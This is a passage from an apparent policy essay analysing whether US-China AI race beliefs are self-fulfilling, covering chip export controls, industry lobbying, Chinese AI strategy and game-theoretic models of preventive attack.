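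That same month JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their spying and propaganda. China's Foreign Ministry replied that it opposed "drawing ideological lines", according to The Nation's *China urges against drawing 'ideological lines' in AI development*. The US government later put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and the international network of safety institutes left Chinese institutions out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that both decisions made cooperation on safety harder.

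### The American plan of July 2025

The White House opened its AI plan of July 2025 by declaring that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. According to her account, reported in Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

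This is the most direct evidence that American race language has affected the debate inside China, and it is a single remark that an American passed on. The effect is plausible, because an official in Beijing who wants companies to be careful will lose more arguments if colleagues can point to a rival that has announced a race for dominance. But we can't tell from the remark which decisions turned out differently. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for global AI governance that called for AI to be safe and controllable.

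The remark also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the plan's language and how much from its policies. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that talk of a race itself does harm, because it encourages policymakers to interpret even precautionary measures as offensive ones, and that this can become self-reinforcing. Researchers could test this by showing Chinese officials the same American policy with and without the word "race" and asking what they thought its purpose was.

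### Why a call for restraint sounded like containment

Beijing reacted with suspicion when Amodei called for a global slowdown in an essay on 12 September 2026. In the essay he also wrote that it would be gravely dangerous for America and everyone else if China took the lead, and he asked Washington to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

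In the reported remarks, Guo objected to treating China as a threat and didn't mention slowing down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government had also rejected calls for a slower pace, because it saw them as an attempt by the United States "to assert its technological dominance".

Amodei wanted democracies to keep a large lead so that they could be careful. To China, a slowdown combined with chip restrictions looks like a way to keep it behind permanently. Chinese leaders also heard Amodei ask for restraint on terms that favoured America at about the same time as President Trump refused restraint altogether.

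Chinese officials now write about the dangers of both American AI and AI itself. The weekend of Amodei's essay, the head of China's Ministry of State Security published his own, accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. He also wanted China to speed up work on a system for managing AI risks, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. Xi Jinping had warned in June of a "loss of control" over AI.

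It is hard to tell from such statements how alarmed Chinese officials are, because the Foreign Ministry answers every American measure in similar terms. In April 2026, when Washington accused China over the intellectual property of AI laboratories, Guo called the claims "utterly groundless" and demanded an end to "technological coercion" (CGTN, *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson*, 2026). In June his colleague Mao Ning said AI should not "slide into competition and confrontation" (China Daily, 2026).

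### The controls of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they can't legally buy. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that amount at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, a tiny number for frontier training. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

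American and Chinese officials described this rule differently. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions. China's Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted.

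The wording of the announcement probably added to the pressure to race. The title of the BIS press release refers to "American super intelligence technology", the Trump administration's term for AI. The rule covers ordinary advanced chips, but people who believe the race is winner-take-all use "superintelligence" for the technology they expect to decide it.

In the spiral model, each side misjudges the other, and a state that only wants to defend itself tends to assume its rivals know this. Other course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use "spiral" only for conflicts of this kind and treat those that arise from real security competition separately. The chip dispute involves both misjudgment and real competition. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, called China "our foremost enemy" and said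 the rule would help protect America's lead. Chinese officials who think the controls are there to hold China back are therefore right. They might misjudge what Americans would do with the lead, though, and Washington can't easily reassure them about that.

The November rule may have had a cause other than belief in a race. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, attributed it to the scandal over an alleged Chinese spy that had led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign the week before. The scandal might explain the timing, but it explains the rule itself less convincingly, since the House had already passed a bill on remote access in January.

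The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But the meeting was friendly, and Trump told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" while both of them are in charge (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It was their third meeting of the year, and the two governments had extended a trade truce until January 2027. A strong version of the spiral model would predict that relations as a whole get worse, and they don't seem to have done so in 2026, though leaders can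 be friendly for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Is China seeking a decisive lead?

Most public evidence suggests that, as of early 2026, Chinese leaders weren't trying to win a decisive lead in AI. If they had always intended to win one, American conduct would have made little difference to their plans, and the deterrence model would be the better guide.

The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, above all to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only to promise that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is less dramatic than the English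 term. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and officials who think of AI this way have little reason to expect a single winner.

The Chinese government's actions fit these documents. It has not brought the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require, according to Transformer. Private spending is also much lower in China than in the United States. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

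Beijing has even held back from buying American chips. After Trump allowed sales of the H200, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying any, and Graylin writes that remarks by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that none had been sold. A government that thought a few months' delay could mean permanent defeat would surely have taken the chips. Beijing's caution also counts against simple versions of both Jervis's models, since Washington's concession led it neither to relax nor to make bolder demands. Beijing may have decided that a supplier that has cut it off once could do so again, or it may just be protecting its own chipmakers.

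However, low spending is weaker evidence than it looks. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. American controls are one reason they have fewer chips, so the controls may be partly responsible for the lack of a Chinese race to AGI, as their supporters hoped.

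However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Graylin, who thinks Washington exaggerates the race, concedes that the state can direct these companies when it believes vital interests are at stake. The state has already pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. China also wants AI for its armed forces, and the 2017 plan called for closer links between civilian and military research. This shows that Beijing, like Washington, wants a stronger military, but not that it expects AGI to decide which country dominates the world.

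A government secretly planning to race to superintelligence would leave that out of its published plans, so those plans are weak evidence of its private intentions. Governments also write them for several audiences, and leaders may exaggerate their wish to cooperate. But a large programme would need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so it would be harder to hide than its purpose. And anyone who treats China's silence about AGI as a sign of secrecy will never find evidence that it isn't racing.

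In 2024, the physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in technology, met Chinese investors, researchers and officials and reported that they had no interest in an AI arms race. According to a summary that Obsolete reproduces, they had a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up a few years after any important breakthrough and make more money from it. His account suggests that Beijing could change its mind if it lost that confidence.

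Waiting and copying makes sense only if a lead is temporary. If Chinese leaders came to accept the prize belief, they would lose their reason to wait, even if their view of American intentions hadn't worsened. American talk of decisive advantage could persuade them, and so could the recent speed-up in AI research. Most of the evidence that China isn't racing predates the summer of 2026, so it might not reflect such a change.

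### What would China have done anyway?

Biggs's test is to ask how China would have behaved if Americans had not believed in a race. Its broad ambitions would probably have been much the same. Beijing issued a three-year plan for AI in May 2016 (translated in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). Triolo and Goodrich note in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

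China's wish to make its own chips also predates the AI controls. It set up a chip fund in 2014, and its "Made in China 2025" programme, announced in 2015, aimed to replace imported technology in many industries. China also built up its electric car, battery and solar panel industries without a comparable American export ban forcing it to. Even if China could have freely bought Nvidia's best chips, it would almost certainly still have subsidised its own.

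The United States was already putting pressure on China in this earlier period. It restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, a few months before the second chip fund. The restrictions may have strengthened the case for self-reliance in Beijing, but they had little to do with AGI.

The controls probably did more to change what private companies wanted. The state could urge them to use Chinese chips, but a company that could buy better ones from Nvidia had little reason to do so. Once it couldn't rely on Nvidia, it had to help make Chinese chips work. Graylin reports that developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu are now adapting models to these chips and have trained some on them. He predicts that further restrictions will speed this up.

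Graylin also thinks the controls have failed to hold Chinese models back, because he estimates that their lag behind American models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. But the gap might have narrowed faster without them, and part of the narrowing may come from training on American models' answers. Graylin accepts that limits on chipmaking equipment held Chinese manufacturers back in the short term and that their products are still one or two generations behind. The controls have probably left China with less computing power now and will probably make it less dependent on American suppliers later. It is harder to say how much of this comes from American belief in a race, because a government worried only about China's army might have imposed similar controls.

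### Which links are documented?

The exchange contains several causal claims that people tend to accept or reject together. The evidence for them is very uneven:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Americans treated China's AI plans as a challenge | Documented: an official commission cited them and recommended tighter controls |
| Belief in a race to AGI led to the chip controls | Partly documented: press reports describe this motive, but the official reason was military |
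| Beijing thinks the controls are meant to hold China back | Documented in public statements from several ministries |
| The controls led China to restrict mineral exports | Inferred from the timing and the choice of minerals, and very likely |
| The controls sped up China's work on its own chips | Inferred: likely, though the work began earlier |
| Race language weakened Chinese advocates of safeguards | One second-hand remark |
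| American conduct made China race towards AGI | Inferred, and doubtful on the evidence so far |
| Americans took Chinese progress as proof of a race | Documented: David Sacks said so about R1 |

The self-fulfilling account depends most on the claim that American moves have pushed China to race, but this is also its weakest claim. Beijing clearly resents American policy, but has responded mainly with trade measures and more support for industries it already wanted to build. This could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI offers a winner-take-all prize. For now, belief in a race can keep growing in Washington even if Beijing's approach stays the same, because Americans can treat a private Chinese company's success as proof that the Chinese state is racing.

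## Do race beliefs drive American policy, or serve interests that exist anyway?

When David Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 proved Trump right, he was using the race to defend a decision already made. If American politicians and companies usually invoke the race this way, changing their beliefs would have little effect on policy. The answer seems to differ by policy. The belief that the winner would gain a decisive advantage probably shaped the Biden administration's later chip controls, but companies that cite China to oppose AI regulation seem to be pursuing aims they had before Washington worried about AGI.

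### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

The first explanation is that officials and executives sincerely believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first could dominate everyone else, and that they act as anyone with that belief would.

The second is self-interest. Companies want contracts, capital and light regulation, agencies want bigger budgets, and mentioning China helps both get what they want. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, argues that since the mid-2010s people with industry motives have used the idea of a US-China AI arms race mainly to resist regulation.

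The third is great-power rivalry. The United States and China have conflicting interests and would compete over any technology with large military and economic uses, even if nobody had heard of AGI.

Most of the time these explanations predict the same behaviour. All three, for example, lead one to expect the Pentagon to spend more on AI. They differ when belief and interest conflict, or when the people in charge stop expecting AGI:

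| Explanation | When acting on the belief would cost money | When officials don't expect AGI soon |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | People accept the cost | Talk of a race fades and policy relaxes |
| Interest | The argument changes to suit whoever would pay | Talk of a race continues, with a new meaning of "winning" |
| Rivalry | The state overrules companies where its military is concerned | Competition continues much as before |

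### The lobbying record

The fullest account of the second explanation is *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces how the technology industry has used the race with China to advance policies including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four draws on the paper in an article for Transformer, which collects congressional testimony, advertisements, company submissions, contracts, donations and the careers of officials.

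Technology companies were citing competition with China well before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, which also pushed for more military AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 advice to the White House, using the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data.

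Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, called it an "open secret" in Washington that you can get something done by attaching the word "China" to it.

The paper describes two groups of insiders who both said they were trying to win the AI race but favored opposite policies. The group with influence under Biden included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the think tanks CSET and RAND, and the foundation Open Philanthropy. It wanted to restrict China's supply of chips. The group around Trump, which has ties to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel, has put more weight on selling American technology abroad and removing rules at home.

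This record shows who used the argument and who gained, but not what anyone believed or whether officials would have decided differently without the lobbying. The Pentagon hardly needed persuading, since its own head, Mark Esper, was asking technology companies in 2019 to work with the military because of China's ambitions. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives it a connection to the story it reports.

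In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a broader claim. He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He thinks the story is dangerous because it could fulfil itself. His claim is about that particular race, and in The Wire China he and Kristy Loke call competition between the two countries "inevitable for now". Knowing who promotes the story doesn't tell us whether they believe it. Rendall and colleagues think some of them probably do, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

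### Sales pitches and sincere bets

According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the magazine's report that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

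If the report is right, this case strongly favours the interest explanation, because Altman made an alarming factual claim to the people best placed to check it, and they couldn't confirm it. He may have believed a rumour, though, and a sincere person would also have asked for money. The episode also shows a government resisting a race belief by looking for evidence first.

The commission that proposed an American Manhattan Project in 2024 provides only weak evidence that race beliefs serve existing interests, because a possible conflict of interest doesn't prove insincerity. Jacob Helberg, the member who told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, is an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, according to Transformer. Obsolete found basic errors in the commission's report, including a self-contradictory definition of AGI and repeated references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.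 The week before the report came out, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had warned a Washington think tank of a "compute gap" with China.

The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 is a better test. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had written in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance.

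Andreessen was also worried about espionage. Fortune (2024) reported in March that he compared AGI to the atomic bomb, whose secrets Soviet spies stole from Los Alamos, and thought American AI laboratories had very poor security. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against theft. Anyone who most feared China getting AGI had reason to like that part of the bill, or at least to ask for a version that kept it, but the campaign presented the whole bill as helping China.

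Andreessen could sincerely have thought that the harm from the bill's other provisions would outweigh the benefit of better security. Still, this case is fairly strong evidence that race beliefs serve existing interests. It is less clear that the China argument decided the outcome. California's legislature passed the bill despite the campaign, and when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, his main stated objection was that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

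Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, so he profits if people follow his advice. Transformer reports that the fund manages more than $1.5 billion.

Aschenbrenner's investments fit the interest explanation, but a sincere believer would have made the same ones. His fund would lose money if AI stalled, so running it is some evidence that he expects rapid progress. It is almost no evidence of whether he believes what he wrote on China, because chip and energy shares rise with demand for data centres whether companies build them to defeat Beijing or to sell chatbots.

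### Two administrations and their chips

The Biden administration's chip controls are the best evidence of sincere belief in an AI race. They cost American companies sales in one of their largest markets. The administration tightened them even though Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and the trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pushed back. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a defence audience, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period", as Zero Shot Press' *The Geopolitical Chessboard* (2026) recounts.

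Some of the people behind the policy had been thinking about AI risk for years. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, traces the controls to a few officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI in general, then increasingly about China, which they thought could gain "unspecified advantages" by reaching AGI first. Officials can sincerely believe that reaching AGI first would bring advantages without having worked out what those advantages are.

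Some companies did gain from the chip export controls. Anthropic has called for tighter ones, which hold back its Chinese competitors and do little harm to its own business, since it buys chips and doesn't sell them. But commercial interests can't easily explain why the government sided with a young AI company against Nvidia and the largest cloud providers. Ordinary rivalry with China is a more serious alternative. The official reason for the October 2022 controls was China's military modernisation, and a government that had never heard of AGI might have imposed something similar. The controls are therefore quite strong evidence for belief over commercial interest, but only slight evidence for belief over rivalry, and mainly for the period after ChatGPT.

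Trump's advisers still describe AI as a race with China, but they have dropped the idea of a winner-take-all prize for reaching AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". From outside government, R Street's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* similarly argues that China will supply the foundations of an AI-driven world unless the United States spreads its own technology faster. A race of this kind has no fixed end, and a country that comes second one year hasn't permanently lost.

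If the prize belief had been driving policy, talk of a race should have faded along with the expectation of AGI. It didn't, so for 2025 this case counts strongly against the first explanation, but it doesn't help us choose between the other two. Several of the advisers came from companies that stood to gain. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. But rival powers also normally promote their national industries abroad, and a president who wants to deregulate will hire people from the industry who agree with him.

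The contrast with Biden is sharpest in Trump's decision on Nvidia's H200 chip. In 2025, soon after publishing a plan titled "Winning the Race", the administration angered many security experts by letting Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, to China, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In December, two years after Raimondo's speech, Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 to vetted Chinese customers and said the US government would take 25 per cent of the revenue.

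Nobody who thought computing power would decide which country dominates the world would sell it to the rival in return for a quarter of the price. Rendall and colleagues conclude only that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Nvidia had an obvious interest in the sales. NUS BizBeat describes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, as an "unofficial go-between" for the American and Chinese governments, at the head of a company with over 80 per cent of the world market for AI chips. Hashim, in *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, argues that Huang's advice may suit Nvidia's market share but requires him to deny the implications of selling China his best chips.

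Supporters of the sales also have an argument based on rivalry. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger reason to make its own. Someone could sincerely believe this while expecting a long competition with no decisive moment. The H200 decision is therefore very strong evidence that the prize belief was not guiding American policy at that time, but only moderate evidence that commercial interest mattered more than rivalry. The remote-access rule of November 2026 moved policy back towards restriction soon after Huang resigned, which is weak evidence that his access to the White House had mattered.

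### Asking to be slowed down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked for limits on the development of advanced AI, including his own company's. He also argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they led projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*

Anthropic's support for slowing down is evidence that it sincerely believes AI is dangerous, because slowing down would cost it money and it later delayed a training run by six weeks. Self-interest seems too clever an explanation for a company giving up part of its lead over OpenAI, although a leading company can survive rules that would cripple a smaller one, and those who ask for regulation first get to help write it. Keeping China behind, by contrast, costs Anthropic nothing and handicaps some of its competitors. Both belief and self-interest would lead Anthropic to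 support it, so that support isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

Critics have questioned both Amodei's warnings about AI and his warnings about a Chinese lead. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* responds to an essay in which he favoured starting with transparency rules, and asks why his proposals were so timid if the danger was so extreme. Its author, Hashim, worries that people will dismiss the warnings as a chief executive's attempt to shape regulation in his favour. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He also thinks Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but treats China's AI as an obedient weapon of the state. This is a little unfair, since the passage Bauschard quotes says that Chinese projects would also risk losing control. But Bauschard is right that leading in AI is not the same as dominating militarily,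 and Amodei's sincerity is not evidence that one would lead to the other.

### The reply from those who think the rivalry is real

People who take the threat from China seriously can accept nearly all of the evidence about lobbying without changing their minds. Companies can exaggerate a real threat because they profit from warning about it.

They can also point to people with little commercial interest in the race. Arbel and Tokson note that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI "will fall behind everywhere", a rare point of agreement between Democrats and Republicans. Bauschard, despite his criticism, rejects the idea that America should give up on AI and trust its adversaries to follow. An article in Lawfare describes technology executives using China to fend off antitrust action, yet finds justifiable security arguments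 for export controls and investment restrictions. Even Hashim, a co-author of *When the Chips Are Down*, writes that losing its lead in AI models would hurt America, and that the harm will grow as the models improve.

The hawks' argument doesn't depend on superintelligence either. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank associated with Eric Schmidt, bases its case on ordinary digital technology. It warns that the world would become much less free if the Chinese Communist Party and Chinese companies controlled the platforms that people, businesses and governments rely on. On this view, critics who wait for proof that Beijing wants AGI are naive, because China could do great damage with much less advanced technology.

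This is a convincing reply to anyone who says Silicon Valley invented the rivalry. The United States and China were fighting over telecoms equipment and chips before most officials had heard of AGI, and China has large ambitions of its own. But while the rivalry is a good reason to restrict chip exports and protect models from theft, it is a poor reason to stop California from requiring safety tests and an even poorer one to loosen copyright law.

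The reply also leaves out what belief in a winner-take-all prize adds to an existing rivalry. The United States and China would probably compete whatever they believed about the prize, but this belief affects how much risk they will accept.

### Why a sales pitch can still start a race

Belief and interest are hard to separate partly because each attracts the other. Investors looking for enormous returns will favour founders who think AI is the most important technology in history, so the industry can fill with believers without anyone lying. Governments then recruit from the industry for its expertise. People who repeat an argument for money may also come to believe it. Jack Snyder, a political scientist whose work Rendall and colleagues cite, described a similar process in *Myths of Empire* (1991), in which groups that profit from expansion exaggerate foreign threats and leaders can end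 up trapped by their own side's propaganda.

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Officials depend on AI companies to tell them what AI can do, and may fail to discount what those companies say about China.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is racing, and a company then warns that it is. The company would give this warning with 90 per cent probability if China were racing and, because warnings are good for business, with 60 per cent probability if it weren't. The official should then raise the estimate only to 27 per cent. But if the official mistakes the company for a neutral expert, who would give the warning with only 10 per cent probability if China weren't racing, the estimate rises to 69 per cent. In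 the stag hunt with the original payoffs, a state should race once it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above one-third, so misjudging one company's motives would be enough to start a race.

Repeated warnings can do the same damage. Even if the official correctly discounts each warning, a second one raises the estimate to 36 per cent, which is above the threshold. That increase is justified only if the second company has its own information. If both companies have read the same essay, or pay the same lobbyist, the second warning should not change the estimate.

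Once the government acts, its motives matter much less to the rival. A Chinese company that can't buy chips loses the same amount whether Washington fears superintelligence or is doing a favour for a domestic industry. Segal (2019), writing during Trump's first term, found that Trump's unpredictable conduct had left Beijing unsure of Washington's ultimate aims. Yet Chinese policymakers and analysts widely agreed that American technology policy had one purpose, to contain China. They had little to gain from assuming otherwise, because preparing for a plan that turned out to be only a sales pitch would waste some money, while ignoring a real plan could leave China permanently behind.

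A belief adopted for gain may also be harder to correct than an honest mistake. Evidence that China has no Manhattan Project for AI could change the mind of an official who sincerely feared one, but a company that uses the fear to win contracts has no reason to welcome it. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The fund will keep promoting this argument through several elections, regardless of what China does.

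But commercial interest doesn't always push towards a race. Nvidia earns more when the two countries trade, and it spent years arguing against the restrictions that Beijing resents most. If Chinese leaders had concluded from the H200 decision that Washington would sell almost anything at the right price, they would have had less reason than the speeches suggested to fear an American bid for dominance.

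## Could belief in a coming decisive lead trigger a preventive attack?

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI can try to sabotage or attack the rival's work as well as speed up its own. An open war between the United States and China over AI alone seems unlikely, mainly because both have nuclear weapons. Sabotage is much more likely, and fear of losing the race could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

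### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War wastes lives and money, so two states should nearly always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a declining state may choose to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

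Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking all of it, and each would lose 10 from the fighting whoever won. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each, less than the 50 each would get from an even split. But suppose that in a few years one of them will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. It could then expect 80 from a war, so it wouldn't accept less than 80 in a deal, leaving the other at most 20. The declining state does better by fighting now for an expected 40. The rising state would gladly promise to keep to an even split, since an early war hurts it too, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is strong.

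Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the size and speed of a shift in power affect whether a declining state attacks. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. The declining state has to fight only if its chance of winning will fall by more than 20 percentage points, which matches the two sides' combined loss. If its chance were going to fall from 50 to 45 per cent, it could still get as much as 55 in a later deal, so peace might remain the better choice. Historians often cite fear of decline as one reason Germany went to war in 1914 and Japan in 1941.

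The prize belief implies a shift in power about as large and sudden as anyone could imagine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if a state won't or can't credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. An American president would struggle to make that commitment credible, because no president can bind the next one and China can't count AI capabilities the way it could count missiles. American statements also make such a commitment harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei hoped AI superiority would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day help countries make binding commitments, but a state that fears AGI has to decide whether to attack before anyone has built it.

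Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect, because they make war so destructive. If each side lost 60 by fighting in the example, their combined loss of 120 would exceed the whole prize, and no shift in power could make an early war worthwhile.

### How sure would an attacker need to be?

A simplified calculation illustrates how a lagging state might weigh these two effects. Let *V* be the value it places on the present situation, *W* the value of attacking, and *L* the value of living under a rival's decisive lead. If it believes the rival's lead will prove decisive with probability *p*, the expected value of waiting is (1 − *p*)*V* + *pL*. Attacking is better if *p* is above (*V* − *W*)/(*V* − *L*).

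With *V* at 50, the thresholds are:

| Type of attack | Value of attacking | Threshold if *L* = 0 | Threshold if *L* = −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 45 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Limited strike | 30 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Strike that risks nuclear retaliation | −50 | Never | 0.4 |

An attack can be worth as little as −50 even if nuclear war is unlikely. A strike worth 30 if it stayed limited would be worth −50 on average if it had an 8 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange worth −970.

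When *L* is 0, such a strike isn't worthwhile even if the rival is certain to win. If officials come to think that losing means subjugation, and put *L* at −200, the strike becomes worthwhile once the probability that the rival will win reaches 0.4. The technology and the balance of forces could be the same in both cases.

The probability *p* combines several judgments, including whether the lead will last and whether it can overcome a nuclear deterrent. In the earlier example, four requirements, each with a 70 per cent chance of being met, gave a *p* of 24 per cent. A government with that estimate would prefer sabotage to waiting, but it would prefer a limited strike to waiting only if it also feared subjugation.

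These thresholds assume that the attack removes the threat. If sabotage costs 5 whether or not it succeeds, and has a one in four chance of working, its threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.4. A limited strike that costs 20 and works half the time has a threshold of 0.8. Poor odds of success therefore discourage an attack considerably, but fear of subjugation weakens this restraint. With *L* at −200, the threshold for the same sabotage is only 0.08.

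### A mistaken fear can have the same effect

This calculation can lead to an attack even if the attacker is wrong about the rival's lead. Similarly, Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks leaders' expectations of AGI matter more for deterrence than how quickly it is approaching or what it will actually do. Enthusiasts have credited AGI with the power to overwhelm any defence, block a nuclear attack, transform the economy and manipulate a rival's politics. A leader who wrongly believed just one of these claims might order an attack because of it.

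People who want governments to take AI seriously face a dilemma. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, asks whether it is better to tell policymakers everything about how powerful AI could become, or to say little and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. Most people would choose to tell them, but officials who believe in powerful AI also have more reason to consider a preventive attack. It would help to distinguish the claim that AI will be powerful from the claim that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else, because only the second gives a rival a strong motive for war.

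A leading state that expects an attack also has reason to hide its data centres, scatter them or put them underground, and to finish its work before the rival is ready to strike. The rival then has less information and less time, so it has to guess how close the leader is. As in the stag hunt, each side's precautions give the other a reason to take more. Mueller notes that a defensive strategy can include destroying the adversary's means of attack in advance, so a government that only wanted to protect its own laboratories might start a conflict.

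Katzke and Futerman doubt that a project as large as building superintelligence could stay secret. If they are right, trying to hide it could arouse suspicion without providing much protection. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Mueller, argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, and that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Her view seems optimistic, since a state that expects sabotage will probably become less transparent as it speeds up.

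### Would nuclear deterrents survive?

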